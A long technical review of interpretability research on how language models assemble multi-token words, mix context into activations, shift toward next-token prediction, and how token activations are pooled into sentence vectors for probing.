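As the whole word becomes readable from the activations, its individual tokens become harder to read. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B to identify the token at a given position, the next token or one of the three before it. At most positions, the accuracy for current and earlier tokens declined gradually from layer to layer, but at the last token of a multi-token word or name, it dropped sharply within the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for instance, the probes soon fail to identify either token. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name, and probes on single-token names could still identify the preceding token almost every time.

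"Erasure" here means only that a linear probe can no longer recover the token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, under standard training, two different inputs to a decoder almost surely produce different final activations at the last token. Billions of comparisons on six models also found no two different inputs with the same activation. So in principle, the activation at "Wars" still distinguishes "Star Wars" from every other text ending in "Wars", even when a linear probe cannot recover the tokens.

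Feucht and colleagues used the drop to search for units that the model treats as single words. For a token t and an offset i, let δ(t, i) be the fall, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that a probe gives to the correct token at position t + i. A sequence of n tokens from position p to position q then has the erasure score

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σₜ Σᵢ s(t, i) δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n),

where t runs from p to q and i takes the values −1 and −2. The sign s(t, i) is +1 if position t + i lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies outside. The score is high when the tokens inside a sequence become unreadable and those before it don't.

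Suppose a tokenizer splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary", every drop inside the word is 0.8, and every drop for tokens before it is 0.1. The whole word has four drops inside it and three outside, so its score is (4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.1) / 7 ≈ 0.41. The sequence "g", "ary" scores −0.02, because the drops for "Cal" are now subtracted. To segment a document, the algorithm scores every possible sequence, then accepts them from highest to lowest, skipping any that overlap one already accepted.

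The method finds some real units but misses most of them. In 500 Wikipedia articles, it recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7B, of which 44.9% were multi-token words or names. Those words and names were only about 1.6% of the multi-token words and names in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names. Some of the others were plausible phrases such as "gold medalists", but the highest-scoring sequence in one article was ". After the Games she commented" plus the quotation mark that followed. There is no independent list of the units a model uses, so a sequence like this could reflect either the model or a fault in the score. Character offsets remain far more reliable for matching activations to words.

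There is also evidence besides erasure for the last subword's role. Attention layers are made up of parallel units called heads, and a later paper, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), found some that help to copy whole words from earlier in a text. When the next word to copy is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", these heads draw mainly on "ane". Disabling them in Llama-2-7B made the model less accurate at translating and at naming synonyms, but not at copying nonsense tokens. Later computation in the model thus takes a word's meaning from its last subword, the position that analysts commonly choose.

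### Measuring whether a word came together

Reading a word from the activations at a position shows that the word is present there, but not how the model assembled it. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter traced this assembly using words that Llama-2-7B's tokenizer keeps whole. They ran the model on each word twice, once as its normal single token and once artificially split, such as "ta" and "ble" for "table".

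Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two activations near the end of the model:

canonicity = cos(h_split(30, last piece), h_whole(30, word)).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second of 32 and layer 30 is the second-to-last. They chose layer 30 because similarity at that layer tracked the model's predictions best. The most likely next token was the same as for the whole word in 78% of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth.

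A model can fail to assemble a word from its pieces, as it did with one split of "advanced". When Busigin and Pinter split the word into "ad" and "vanced", the predictions closely matched those for the whole word, with continuations such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", as an English speaker would, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". Similarly, splitting "shown" into "sh" and "own" gave a canonicity of 0.96, while "show" and "n" gave 0.29. These examples show that a linguistically sensible split can work worse than an arbitrary one, perhaps because a single letter can begin so many other words. But Busigin and Pinter picked their further examples, including "shown", from the words with the largest gaps, so these don't show how often splits fail.

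### Separating the work of attention and the MLP

To find out which part of the model makes a split succeed, Busigin and Pinter paired successful and failed splits that share one piece. The table gives an example of each kind, with canonicity in brackets.

| What differs | Successful split | Failed split |
|---|---|---|
| First piece | "po" + "or" (0.91) | "err" + "or" (0.48) |
| Second piece | "fo" + "lder" (0.94) | "fo" + "od" (0.51) |

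If only the first piece differs between two runs, the second position starts with the same vector in both, so any difference there must come through attention. If only the second piece differs, the model attends to the same first piece in both runs, so the difference in outcome must come mainly from how it processes the second piece.

Busigin and Pinter tested this with activation patching, which replaces a vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another. For "poor" and "error", the procedure is:

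1. Run the model on "po" and "or", and save the output of layer 1 attention at "or".
2. Run it on "err" and "or", insert the saved vector at the same place, and let the remaining layers run.
3. Compare the activation at layer 30 with that of the single token "poor".

Averaged over all pairs of this kind, the similarity to the successful word was 0.44 without patching and 0.69 with it, while the successful split scored 0.91. Patching therefore closed (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44), or 53%, of the gap. Patching in a vector from an unrelated word closed 8%. Patching any earlier component had no effect, and no component in a later layer had as large an effect.

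When only the second piece differed, the same attention patch closed 1% of the gap, but patching the output of the layer 1 MLP closed 53%. The two equal percentages come from separate sets of pairs, so they aren't shares of one total. Together, the results support a two-stage process in which attention brings in a signal about the first piece and the MLP combines it with the second. In the pairs with different first pieces, patching also made the model's most likely next token match that of the successful word more often, in 27.6% of runs instead of 3.5%.

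Layer 1 attention also carries information between ordinary words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the experiment with pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that applies to both cases, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for separate words and 50.8% for split words. The signal has a strong effect but only weakly resembles the finished word. The three most important heads wrote vectors with an average cosine similarity of 0.053 to the whole word's starting vector, so an analyst who looked for the word in the attention output alone would probably miss it.

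The two main accounts disagree about what the MLP does. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving the word from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter scaled the output of the layer 1 MLP from zero to four times its normal size and found that canonicity changed smoothly, rising from 0.78 at zero to 0.95 at normal size and then declining. They conclude that the MLP doesn't look up a stored word. That seems too strong, since scaling a vector the MLP had retrieved whole could also change canonicity smoothly. The experiment does show that the layer 1 MLP's effect is graded rather than all-or-nothing.

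### Evidence from the weights alone

Patching depends on the words that researchers choose. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, avoided this by studying the weights of GPT-2 without running the model on any text. They split the attention scores in its first layer into parts that depend on the tokens, on their positions, or on both. For a current token i and an earlier token j, the part that depends only on the two tokens is

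eᵢ W eⱼᵀ / (σᵢσⱼ),

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the tokens' starting vectors, W is a matrix from the attention head, and σᵢ and σⱼ are scaling factors. A high value means that the head gives j extra weight when the current token is i.

When the current token was "iens", one head gave the highest score of all 50,257 tokens to " sap", which completes "sapiens", and the second highest to "Al", which completes "Aliens". Kamoda and colleagues measured how well the scores predicted which tokens often precede a given token in a large collection of web text. The best head reached an average AUROC of 0.88, while others were near or below 0.5. The parts of the scores that depend on position favoured nearby tokens. The first layer of GPT-2 can therefore find earlier pieces that are close by and likely to belong to the same word.

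This supports the first stage of the account from patching, though in a different model and layer. It cannot show how the MLP uses the information or whether the final word is correct. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't explain how the model avoids merging neighbouring words that are already complete. The method found names such as "Peter Jackson" as well as split words, so a strong link between two tokens doesn't by itself mean that they form one word.

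### Longer words and other models

Words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble. Busigin and Pinter measured this by patching the full activation at the last piece, one layer at a time, in pairs of words whose first pieces differed. In Llama-2-7B, the patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for words of two pieces, by layer 5 for words of three or four, and by layer 6 for words of six. The third piece added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one.

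The middle pieces help pass information along. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the activations at all the middle positions with those from a failed split, canonicity at the end fell by up to 9% for words in three pieces and 21% for words in five. Distance matters too. When the middle piece of three differed instead of the first, the patch reached 80% at layer 3.

Across the twelve models they tested, the depth also varied with how each model represents token order. Some models add a learned vector for each absolute position, such as position 17. Others use relative encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. RoPE does this by rotating vectors, and ALiBi by lowering the attention score as the distance grows. The table gives the first layer at which patching closed at least 80% of the gap.

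| Position encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | GPT-J, Llama-2, Gemma-2, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned | GPT-Neo, two GPT-2 models, two OPT models | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

Size doesn't explain the difference, since both the RoPE group and the learned group include small and large models. The most informative comparison is between GPT-J, which uses RoPE, and GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, because they share a tokenizer and training corpus. For words in two pieces, GPT-J needed 1 layer and GPT-Neo needed 5. But they also differ in size, and twelve models are too few to exclude other causes. Busigin and Pinter suggest that relative encodings let a head pick out the previous token immediately, while models with learned positions must first identify which token that is. They haven't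 tested this explanation, and the results of Kamoda and colleagues complicate it a little, because GPT-2's learned positions already favour nearby tokens in the first layer.

More extreme splits show that relative encoding doesn't guarantee early assembly. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three newer models questions split into single characters. At each layer, they counted how many of the question's normal tokens were among the five closest matches to any activation. Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96% of them, most in the early layers. Llama-3.2-3B recovered about a quarter early on and most of the rest only in the middle to late layers, though both use RoPE. Blocking attention between the characters of the same token in the first five layers reduced recovery in every model.

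Recovery was generally harder for longer tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, the recovery rate fell from 86% for tokens of two characters to 39% for tokens of five or more. But when Yang and colleagues split the text into characters, Qwen's accuracy on easy science questions dropped by only 2.3 percentage points, with 53.8% of tokens recovered. Llama-3.2-3B lost 35.8 points, although more of its tokens (69.9%) were recovered. A low recovery score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the word, which may be present in a form that the comparison misses.

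### Predicting which words fail

If the model assembles words early, its early activations should show whether it will succeed. Busigin and Pinter took the fifths of split words with the highest and lowest canonicity, averaged each group's activations at the last piece, and subtracted one average from the other. Successful splits score higher along the resulting direction. At layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words. A direction fitted to words in Wikipedia sentences reached 0.97. The direction from isolated words reached 0.91 on new words in sentences, so at this layer it seems to depend little on the surrounding text.

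Across the twelve models, the predictor's AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. These scores would probably be lower for a random sample of words, because the test left out the middle 60%, where success and failure are hardest to distinguish. The predictor could still help an analyst find badly assembled words before training a probe on them.

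### Choosing the position and layer together

Even in a decoder, the last subword isn't a good choice in every layer. At the start, its activation represents only that piece. At layer 3 of Llama-2-7B, words in two pieces are mostly complete, while words in four pieces usually need two more layers. If a probe improves between layers 1 and 6, the improvement may therefore reflect the assembly of split words, even if the model has already computed the property for unsplit words. Plotting split and unsplit words separately would show this. The deepest layer isn't a good default either, because the current word becomes harder to recover in later layers, possibly as the activation shifts towards predicting the next token.

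The positions of a word's earlier tokens can hold partial words. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, studied natural multi-token words in fourteen languages. When a tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", the model first forms "Lay" at the second token in layer 1, then "Layla" at the last token in layer 5. Averaging the three positions would mix the full name with "L" and "Lay". This can be harmless for a probe, and the mean often works well, as the pooling scores in the previous section show.

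If a model assembles a word badly, there may be no position that gives a usable activation. With "advance" and "d", the first position has no access to the ending, and the last behaves like the start of another word. Averaging the two doesn't repair the error. Low canonicity, which means that the activation differs from the one for the single token, is a warning sign, but a probe might still find the property it needs. Failures may also be more common in some languages than in others. Mehta and colleagues found that new vocabulary entries created from assembled activations worked poorly in languages that the model doesn't officially support, which they attribute to weaker activations.

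Busigin and Pinter's evidence is the most detailed, but it excludes the words that matter most here: rare words, technical terms and names that the tokenizer always splits. They could not test these words because canonicity requires a single-token form. The usual pieces of such words appeared together in training, unlike those of most artificial splits, so the model may assemble them more easily or in another way. For these words, an analyst can use the repetition test of Kaplan and colleagues to find which ones the model can repeat from the chosen activation, then compare the probe's accuracy on those words with its accuracy on the rest. If the probe fails mainly on words the model can't repeat, the problem is probably the word's vector.

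## How far an activation belongs to the word at its position

An analyst who pairs the activation at "soup" with the label "noun" assumes that it represents "soup". The assumption is safe only before the first layer. After that, attention adds information from other positions, and a decoder has to turn the activation into a prediction of the next word. The activation can therefore come to represent the word less closely, even if the tokenizer keeps the word whole or the model assembles it correctly from subwords.

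### Recovering a word and measuring its share

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption on BERT-base, a 12-layer encoder. They measured whether one can identify a token from the activation at its position, and how much the token contributes to that activation compared with the rest of the text.

They call the first property token identifiability. Let xᵢ be the input vector at position i, before any layer has processed it. For each layer ℓ, Brunner and colleagues trained a map g that turns activations back into input vectors. They then looked for the nearest input vector in the same text, written NN below. A token counts as identified if

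NN(g(h(ℓ, i))) = xᵢ.

On 408 short texts from a paraphrase corpus, a linear map identified 93% of tokens from their activations in the last layer. Up to layer 4, the activations stayed close enough to their input vectors to identify tokens without a trained map. Later layers required a map, which differed from layer to layer. A map trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens in layers 11 and 12.

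The test is easier than the 93% figure may suggest. The texts had 58 tokens on average, so the map had to pick the right token from about 58 candidates rather than from BERT's whole vocabulary. The input vectors also encode positions, so a map could succeed partly by recovering them. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because earlier work had found that BERT discards much of its positional information after layer 3.

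For the second measurement they introduced Hidden Token Attribution, which uses gradients. The contribution of the token at position i to the activation at position j in layer ℓ is

c(i, j) = ‖∂h(ℓ, j)/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂h(ℓ, j)/∂xₖ‖.

The numerator is large if a small change to the input vector at i would change the activation at j a lot. The denominator adds up the same quantity for every token in the text, so the contributions to one activation sum to 1. A word's own contribution is c(j, j).

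| | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median contribution of the token at the position | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Tokens that are not the largest contributor to their own activation | 0% | 18% | 30% |

Even 10.7% is about six times what each token would contribute if all 58 contributed equally. Most of the rest came from nearby words, though distant words contributed more in the later layers.

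### Why both findings can hold

It may seem odd that an activation identifies a word that contributes only a tenth of it. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a text has four tokens, each input is a single number, and the activation at the first token is

(x₁, 3x₂ + 3x₃ + 3x₄).

The gradients for the four tokens have sizes 1, 3, 3 and 3, so the first token contributes 10% and each of the others contributes 30%. Yet a linear map recovers the first token perfectly, because the first coordinate is exactly x₁ and the larger contribution from the context is in a different coordinate. BERT's activations have 768 coordinates, which leaves plenty of room to store a token separately from its context.

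The two rates for the last layer suggest that BERT does something similar. About 30% of tokens were not the main contributor to their own activation, but the linear map failed on only 7%. So for at least 23% of tokens, the map identified the right token even though another token contributed more to the activation.

A probe can work well for a property of the word itself, such as its part of speech. But a successful probe at a word's position doesn't show that the property belongs to that word, because the activation can also carry information from other words. If a probe at "soup" detects a complaint, it may be picking up information from "cold", which an encoder can carry over from later in the sentence. Brunner and colleagues could recover neighbouring tokens from an activation, though much less reliably than the token at the position itself.

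### Sensitivity and content

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that a gradient measures how sensitive one vector is to another but does not account for the input vector itself. In the example above, the gradient for the second token is 3 even when x₂ is 0 and the token adds nothing to the activation. A contribution of 10.7% is therefore a share of the activation's sensitivity, not of its content.

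Brunner and colleagues proved that attention weights, an obvious alternative, are ambiguous in longer texts. An attention head in BERT computes a weighted sum of vectors that span at most 64 dimensions. In a text of 66 tokens or more, infinitely many sets of weights generally produce the same output, so the weights alone do not determine how much each token contributed.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, used a decomposition instead. After attention has gathered information from the text, the model adds the position's previous activation back in, through what is called a residual connection, and rescales the result. Kobayashi and colleagues showed that the outcome is an exact sum with one vector per token, plus a constant. They grouped these vectors into a part from the position itself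 and a part from the context, and defined the context-mixing ratio as

r = ‖context part‖ / (‖context part‖ + ‖own part‖).

In BERT-base, the context's share averaged 18.8% per layer. Computed from attention weights alone, it would have been 97.1%. Most of the difference comes from the residual connection, which passes on a much larger vector than attention adds.

This seems to contradict Hidden Token Attribution, which attributed about 70% to the context after a single layer. Part of the gap probably arises because Hidden Token Attribution adds up the sizes of about 57 separate contributions, while the decomposition adds the vectors first and then measures the size of the sum, so contributions that point in opposite directions cancel. The decomposition also leaves out the MLP.

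A low ratio in each layer can still add up to heavy mixing. If a position kept 81.2% of its previous activation in every layer, only about 8% of the original would remain after twelve layers, though this is a rough estimate because ratios of vector lengths don't strictly multiply. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* makes the related criticism that the decomposition counts the whole vector carried forward by the residual connection as the position's own, even though that vector already contains context from earlier layers.

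The same paper proposes value zeroing, which removes a token's contribution and measures the effect. To find out how much position i draws on token j in a given layer, the analyst

1. runs the layer normally and saves the output at i;
2. runs it again with the value vector of j, the information that attention passes on from that token, set to zero in every head, while leaving the attention weights unchanged;
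3. computes the cosine distance between the two outputs, 1 − cos(h′(ℓ, i), h(ℓ, i)).

The value-zeroing score covers the whole layer, including the MLP. Each test sentence had one cue word that determines the form of a hidden word. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". In BERT, a probe tended to distinguish singular from plural better in layers where value zeroing gave the cue word more weight (a correlation of 0.65). The correlation was 0.10 for attention weights and between −0.86 and −0.97 for three gradient methods.

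The negative correlations are weaker evidence against Hidden Token Attribution than they appear, because those three methods took the gradient of the model's final answer, whereas Brunner and colleagues took the gradient of an intermediate activation. Value zeroing's scores, combined across layers, had a correlation of only 0.26 with how much blanking out a word changed BERT's answer, though every other method did worse. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) has since used value zeroing to trace how different cue words influence a target word from layer to layer. This is safer than quoting a single percentage for the amount of mixing, because estimates differ widely between methods and there is no independent standard for judging them.

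### Words in decoder models

All of these measurements come from encoders. In a decoder, only earlier words can mix into an activation, so mixing is more limited near the start of a text.

The broadest recent evidence on decoders comes from *Model Internal Sleuthing*, which trained linear probes to identify a word's lexeme (the base form that "walk" and "walked" share) and its inflection (such as past tense). In English, lexeme accuracy started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth, though decoders with more than 5 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, kept more of that accuracy in their later layers than smaller ones did. Inflection accuracy stayed at about 0.9 to 1.0 throughout. In Turkish, lexeme accuracy dropped from 0.95 to 0.25, averaged over the models tested.

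These results include a control in which the probe has to learn a random label for each word form. The probe did almost as well on this control as it did at predicting the lexeme, which makes it harder to show that the models group "walk" with "walked". This matters less for whether the activations still identify the word, because a probe can learn random labels only if the activations distinguish the word forms.

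Accuracy on the lexeme fell most steeply in encoders, whereas Brunner and colleagues found 93% accuracy in BERT's last layer. The two tasks differed, however. Theirs was to identify a token among those of one short text, and an activation may hold enough information for that but too little to identify a lexeme among all those in the probe's data.

Decoders, like BERT, seem to draw more on nearby context than on distant context. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained an 8-layer decoder and estimated how much information its final state shares with earlier parts of the computation. The most recent positions shared the most information, but earlier ones still shared an appreciable amount.

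### From the current token to the next

In a decoder, the activation at position i has two jobs. It provides information that later positions can read, and it has to predict token i+1. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, show how training pulls it in both directions. Let ℒⱼ be the error in predicting the token after position j. Apart from a constant factor, the training signal that passes through position i is

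∇ᵢℒᵢ + Σⱼ ∇ᵢℒⱼ, with the sum over all j > i.

The first term improves the prediction of the next token, and the second makes the position more useful for all later predictions. Neither term directly rewards the model for preserving the word at position i.

To test whether predicting the next token and storing context compete, Monea and colleagues inserted an extra position after every token and made the predictions there, leaving the original position mainly to store context. At 1.7 billion parameters, this reduced the prediction loss from 2.458 to 2.390. A control that had the extra step but didn't separate the two jobs reached 2.410, so the separation accounts for about 0.020 of the 0.068 improvement. The jobs do seem to compete, but only modestly. *Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 0.02 to 0.03 at 1 billion parameters for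 a design that needs less computation.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained small models with the same architecture on different tasks and estimated how much information each layer's activations contain about the input token. In a model that predicts the next token, this information declined from layer to layer while information about the next token grew. In a model that fills in hidden tokens, as BERT does, information about the input token declined at first and returned in the top two layers. Such a model often has to output the token at its position, so the 93% for BERT may partly reflect its training task and might not carry over to decoders.

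Information about grammar shifted in the same way. Voita and colleagues used labels that specify how a word combines with the words to its left and right. In the next-token model, activations first gained information about the left part of the label, then lost it as they gained information about the right part.

The logit lens makes the shift visible in individual texts. A decoder normally multiplies its last activation by a matrix W to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, applies the same step to earlier layers:

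p(ℓ, i) = softmax(W · norm(h(ℓ, i))),

where norm is the model's final rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In a 48-layer GPT-2, the readouts began as nonsense or rough guesses about the next token and gradually approached the final prediction. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on "oregressive". The input token itself almost never came out on top, even in the early layers.

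The post's first conclusion, that the model discards its input almost immediately, is too strong. According to an addendum, the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, and the rare word "plasma", which the model had to copy later, was especially well preserved. The lens can also miss a word that trained probes can find, because it detects only information in the form that the output step uses.

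Early readouts are also unreliable because training never prepares the middle layers for the output step, as *The Latin Substrate* (2026) points out. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) obtained them by training a separate correction for each layer. *PatchLens* (2026) warns that the model may not use a token that ranks first in a middle layer, since later layers can overwrite it.

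In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) trained probes to read the preceding token from the activations of a standard 12-layer decoder. The token stayed easy to read until layer 10, then abruptly became harder to read. The probe's loss rose from 2.16 to 3.98 by layer 12, so the typical probability it gave the correct token fell from about 12% to 2%. Kim also trained models with separate weights for storing context and for predicting. In these, the preceding token stayed readable through the last layer of the storage part, with a probe loss of 2.03 in one model. Depth alone therefore doesn't explain the drop in the standard decoder, which probably comes from the need to predict. These models have at most a few hundred million parameters, so the exact layers may differ in larger ones.

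An analyst who probes for a property of the current word can check whether the activations have shifted toward representing the next word by training a second probe on the same activations to predict the next word's label. If the second probe becomes about as accurate as the first in the late layers, the activations there have probably shifted. The labels of neighbouring words are correlated (a noun often follows an article, for example), so the trend across layers is more informative than the accuracy in any one layer.

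### Start tokens

Some positions don't correspond to a word. For example, many texts open with a special marker called the start token, whose activation in a decoder is the same whatever text follows.

Later positions nevertheless attend heavily to the start token. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that it receives almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B. They argue that this lets an attention head do almost nothing when no update is needed. One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The start token's value vector is the smallest in the example they plot, so attending to it barely changes the activation.

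Strong attention to the start token also slows mixing between the other positions. Barbero and colleagues measure mixing with the same kind of gradient as Hidden Token Attribution. They estimated it in Gemma 7B by replacing one word, such as "greatest" with "best", and recording how much the other activations changed. The effect spread much further when they removed the start token.

The start token should therefore stay in the input but out of the pooling. Removing it from the input would change the activations of the real words. Including it in a mean over n positions would add the same vector, divided by n, to every text's mean, and a probe could infer the text's length from the size of that addition.

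The start token holds no information about the rest of the prompt because the attention rule prevents it from attending to later tokens. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) changes this rule in a single layer so that the start token can attend to the whole prompt. Without any retraining, the average accuracy of four vision-language models rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting. The gains are small, but they suggest that later positions can use information about the prompt stored at the start token.

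### Filler tokens

Dots between a question and its answer also have no meaning of their own, but their activations can hold a lot of information. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) had DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 answer questions that require an intermediate result, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, without writing out any reasoning. Adding filler after the question, such as dots or counting sequences, raised DeepSeek's accuracy on such questions from 54% to about 72%, and on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. Filler placed before the question didn't help.

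Brauer and colleagues then applied the logit lens to every layer at every filler position. They subtracted the average over many examples to remove what the questions had in common, combined the scores across positions, and used another language model to identify the intermediate result from the 50 highest-ranked tokens. This succeeded in 82% to 94% of cases. Some of this success depends on the second model's ability to pick a plausible candidate, but even without that model, the correct value was among the top two tokens in 35% to 85% of cases.

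When the question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, the first number was readable at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the late layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek answered incorrectly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was not.

To test whether the model uses this information, Brauer and colleagues copied the keys and values that attention reads at the filler positions from one run into a run on a different question. With 100 dots as filler, the answer to the first question rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's candidate tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The filler positions therefore influence the answer, although they rarely determine it alone.

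These tasks have clear intermediate values, which makes the information unusually easy to find. The benefit was also much smaller or absent in a third large model, Qwen 3 480B. Still, the activation at a dot can represent a number that appears nowhere in the text, and the activation at a period in ordinary prose can carry information about its sentence. Dropping all punctuation before pooling would discard both kinds of information, so it is worth probing these positions separately before excluding them.

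## One vector for one sentence

When the input is a single sentence, it matters much less that activations mix information from different words. Attention reaches only tokens in the input, so all the information mixed into an activation comes from that sentence. The analyst needs no character offsets to find the sentence, because it is the whole input, and each input has exactly one label. If "The soup was cold." is labeled "complaint", it is not an error for a probe at "soup" to rely on information from "cold", because the label describes the whole sentence.

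The analyst still has to turn several activations into one vector, and the usual way of doing this depends on the kind of model.

### The standard choices

In a recurrent network, only the final state can depend on every word, so early studies took that state as the sentence vector. But information about the first words has to survive every later update.

BERT places a marker called CLS (for "classification") before the text. Because BERT is an encoder, the activation at this marker can hold information about the full sentence. One of BERT's training tasks also encourages this by using the CLS activation to predict whether one passage follows another. Agarwal notes that decoders have no comparable position because they are trained to predict the next token. *LMK > CLS* (2026) found that CLS vectors represent the beginning of a text more strongly than the rest, but the evidence comes from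 documents of more than 8,000 tokens, so the effect is probably small for one sentence.

Taking the mean of all token activations requires no special token position. According to *NV-Embed* (2024), the mean is the typical choice in encoder models that produce one vector per text. In a decoder, the mean favours early words because the first of n tokens can influence all n activations, while the last can influence only its own. In "The soup was cold.", which has five tokens, "cold" can influence only the last two activations.

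Because the last token can draw on the whole sentence, researchers studying decoders usually use its activation, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) do in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. But this activation may not draw on all parts of the sentence evenly. *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites evidence that it depends heavily on tokens near the end, and *ReverseEOL* (2026) points out that it is biased towards predicting the next token.

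*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) lists three remedies. The first is to put the sentence into a prompt that asks for its meaning in one word, and to take the activation at the end of the prompt. The next token should then summarize the sentence, so the model has to represent the sentence to predict that token. The second is to retrain the decoder to produce sentence vectors. The third is to read a middle layer, which often works better than the final one. Only the third leaves both the model and the input unchanged, which matters to an analyst who wants to know what a model represents when it simply reads a sentence.

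### The ten probing tasks of 2018

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski et al., 2018) is the classic example of the single-sentence design. It tested recurrent and convolutional networks, so its scores are out of date, but its controls are still worth copying.

Each of ten tasks used sentences of 5 to 28 words from a corpus of books, with 100,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Every class was equally common. An encoder turned each sentence into one vector, and a small neural network predicted the label from that vector alone.

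The table gives accuracies in per cent for a recurrent encoder that reads in both directions. "Trained" means the encoder was trained to translate English into French, and "last" and "max" are ways of pooling its states. The word average is the mean of ready-made word vectors that ignore context.

| What the probe has to predict | Guessing | Word average | Untrained, max | Trained, last | Trained, max |
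|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 83.5 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 42.4 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.6 | 81.9 |
| Whether two neighbouring words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 62.3 | 73.7 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
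| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 89.7 | 90.3 |
| Object singular or plural | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.5 | 89.1 |
| Whether a random noun or verb replaces the original | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| Whether two joined clauses are swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 71.2 | 75.4 |

For the trained encoder, max pooling beat the last state on eight of the ten tasks. The gap was widest on the replaced-word task, where the last state did little better than guessing.

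Several controls kept easy cues out of the tasks. Long sentences tend to have deep trees, so Conneau and colleagues sampled sentences to remove this correlation. A classifier given only the length then scored 18.1% on tree depth, about the same as guessing. In the tense task, no target verb form appeared in both the training and the test data, so the probe could not rely on memorised forms. In the task that involved replacing a word, the new word and its neighbours formed pairs about as common as the original ones.

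Even so, the baselines show how easy it is to read too much into a score. The word average reached 89.1% on tense without any information about which verb was the main one, because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb had the most common tense in the sentence. On the replaced-word task, an encoder with random weights did as well as the trained one, so a score of 73% there is not evidence of anything the encoder learned from translation.

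The most misleading scores came from an encoder trained to output grammatical trees. It scored 95.1% on whether the subject was singular or plural, although a manual check found that only 88% of the labels were correct. A parser had produced both the labels and the encoder's training data, and the encoder had learned to repeat the parser's errors.

### Length and word content

Sentence length can still confound probe results for newer models. In *Verifiable but Not Predictable*, Li, Wu and Cui (2026) trained linear probes on sentence vectors from three embedding models, which are built to produce one vector per text. They tested whether the vectors encode how many propositions, or separate units of meaning, a Wikipedia sentence contains. Longer sentences usually contain more propositions, and token count alone had a rank correlation of 0.810 with the human count. Probes on two of the models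 scored lower (0.768 and 0.789), and the probe on the third reached 0.827.

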